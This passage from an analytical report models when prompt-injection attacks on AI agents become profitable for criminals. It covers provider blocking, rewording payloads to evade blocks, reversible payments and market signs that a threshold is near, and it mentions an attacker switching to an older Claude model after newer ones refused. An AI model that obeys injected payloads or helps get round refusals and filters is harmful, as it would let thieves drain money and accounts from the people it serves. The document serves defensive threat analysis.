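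The return on stolen cards can fall. Outpost24's *Carding ecosystem* says the trade is declining because banks have improved their controls and criminals cheat one another. AI developers can also make the alternative more expensive, as when the September operator used an older Claude model after newer ones refused the requests. Each change lowers *R* and brings the switching threshold closer to break-even.

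*R* is zero for a spammer who adds payloads to emails they would send anyway. But someone starting out with $150 to spend this month has to choose between injection and phishing, because DeepStrike lists phishing kits that steal logged-in sessions at $120 to $350 a month.

### Blocking a payload for everyone at once

The formula treats *r* as a fixed number, which assumes that a payload on a platform with twice as many agents gets twice as many exposures. This holds if the provider takes a fixed time to react, say two days, but not if it reacts after a certain number of exposures, for example because enough complaints arrive for somebody to notice.

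Suppose a provider blocks any payload after *B* exposures. The total is then *B* however many agents there are, and the attack breaks even only if

*B*(*dV* − *c*) > *F*.

The maximum earnings no longer depend on the number of agents. If *B* is 10,000 and the average profit is 99 cents, a payload earns at most $9,900. That can cover the cost of a $5,000 attack on a platform of any size, but not a $50,000 attack, however many agents there are. Real providers probably fall in between, since they need some number of exposures to notice an attack and some time to stop it.

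This is the largest difference between agents and the Mac of 2012. Apple had to prepare a fix and wait for millions of owners to install it. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can change a filter or an instruction for all its customers at once, as the bank did with its assistant. Open-source agents on people's own computers have no single operator who can do this, although the company that supplies the model may be able to filter what it receives.

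Attackers can respond by rewording the payload. Suppose each new wording costs $100 and gets another 10,000 exposures. Each one nets $9,800, so a $50,000 attack breaks even with the sixth wording. Central blocking protects users well only if it stops the method as well as the particular text, or if each new wording gets fewer exposures than the last.

### Other ways the estimate can fail

Multiplying *h*, *p* and *A* assumes that they are independent, which they may not be. In the example, half the agents have something to steal and the average success rate is 2%. If companies protect the agents that handle money more carefully, the rate might be 0.5% for those agents and 3.5% for the rest. The average would still be 2%, but the threshold would rise from 51 million agents to 208 million. If careless owners grant the most authority, the rates could be reversed, and the threshold would fall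 to 29 million.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* gives an example of such a link. False news changed decisions in 70% of runs when the researchers set the trading agent to be aggressive, 55% on the medium setting and 28% on the conservative one. People who choose the aggressive setting may also let the agent trade more money. Income per victim isn't fixed in that kind of fraud either, because an attacker who profits by moving a share price may earn nothing from deceiving ten agents but a great deal from deceiving 10,000.

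For stolen logins the effect goes the other way, because a thief who sells too many lowers the price. Nurmi and colleagues cite an estimate that a Russian market for stolen user profiles sold at most 700 a day, for up to $4,000 a day in total. To make $5 million a year at those prices, a criminal would have to sell about 2,400 profiles a day, more than three times the market's estimated maximum.

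Reversible payments also reduce *V*. If banks reverse three quarters of the thefts, the average success brings in $50 instead of $200. With 50% authority, the threshold rises fourfold, to 208 million agents. With 5% authority, it rises sixfold, to 3.3 billion, because the income from each exposure is closer to the cost of each exposure. Agents that can send cryptocurrency, which no bank can reverse, are therefore worth more to a thief than agents with the same spending limit on a card.

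None of this applies to attackers who aren't after money, such as spies, though they share some suppliers with criminals. Recorded Future's *The $0 Transaction That Signaled a Nation-State Cyberattack* describes a reported state espionage campaign in which attackers used a criminal service to check stolen cards, then tried to use the cards to access Anthropic's AI platform. If criminals develop cheap injection tools, spies and saboteurs will be able to rent them too.

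### Signs that a threshold is near

Outsiders cannot observe most of these inputs directly, but criminals reveal some of them when they trade with one another. Advertisements alone are weak evidence, much weaker than customers continuing to pay for a tool. Rapid7, a security company, describes a market full of copycats that use the name of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot whose creator shut it down in 2023. Paubox reports that a newer service, MessiahGPT, charges from $8 a month, and few independent tests show what such products can do.

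| Sign | What it would suggest | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Rents for injection tools hold steady or rise over many months | Buyers earn more than they pay | Atomic, from $1,000 to $3,000 a month |
| Sellers quote different prices for different agent products | Some products have become worth attacking | Stanley, a kit made for Chrome |
| Somebody pays a fixed sum for each hijacked agent | Criminals have a market value for *V* | 43 cents for each Mac |
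| Sellers promise new payloads when a provider blocks the old ones | The business can survive central blocking | Repackaged Windows malware |
| Many small, equal payments from agents reach one account | Thefts are succeeding at scale | None in the published payload cases |
| Card companies report disputed purchases by agents as a separate category | Losses are large enough to track | None in the published payload cases |

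The prices criminals pay for hijacked agents, broken down by product, would be the most direct evidence for the market-share claim. If criminals paid more for a hijacked Codex than for a less popular agent with the same authority to spend money or open files and accounts, popularity itself would be valuable to them. The number of users would matter less than authority if prices depended on authority instead.

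Proofpoint found tools for rent in July 2026, so the rental sign has partly appeared, but its report doesn't show whether customers renewed. Paubox also reports a trade in stolen accounts on legitimate AI platforms. Buyers may want these accounts only to use the model for free, so the trade doesn't yet show what they would pay for access to the things an agent can reach.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides a baseline for judging later changes. Drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, it found that criminals were using AI mainly in trades that were already automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. It found little disruption of established criminal business models. The paper came out in March, before the card thefts, which suggest that at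 least one kind of break-in has since become much cheaper.

They observe that new techniques rarely come from the criminal underground, which mostly adapts what researchers and companies have published, so a delay between a public demonstration and its criminal use is normal and not very reassuring. They also observe that criminal businesses struggle to automate dull work such as moving money and dealing with customers. A service that turns purchases made by hijacked agents into cash would therefore be a stronger warning of mass injection than another program for writing payloads. People who already manipulate search results could get the injected text in front of agents.

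Researchers could look for these signs with existing methods. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three criminal forums for the names of AI models without safety restrictions. It collected 16,106 listings, but only 32 were relevant after filtering and a manual check. Repeating this search every few months with the names of agent products would show when sellers began to treat those products as separate targets and what they charged for each.
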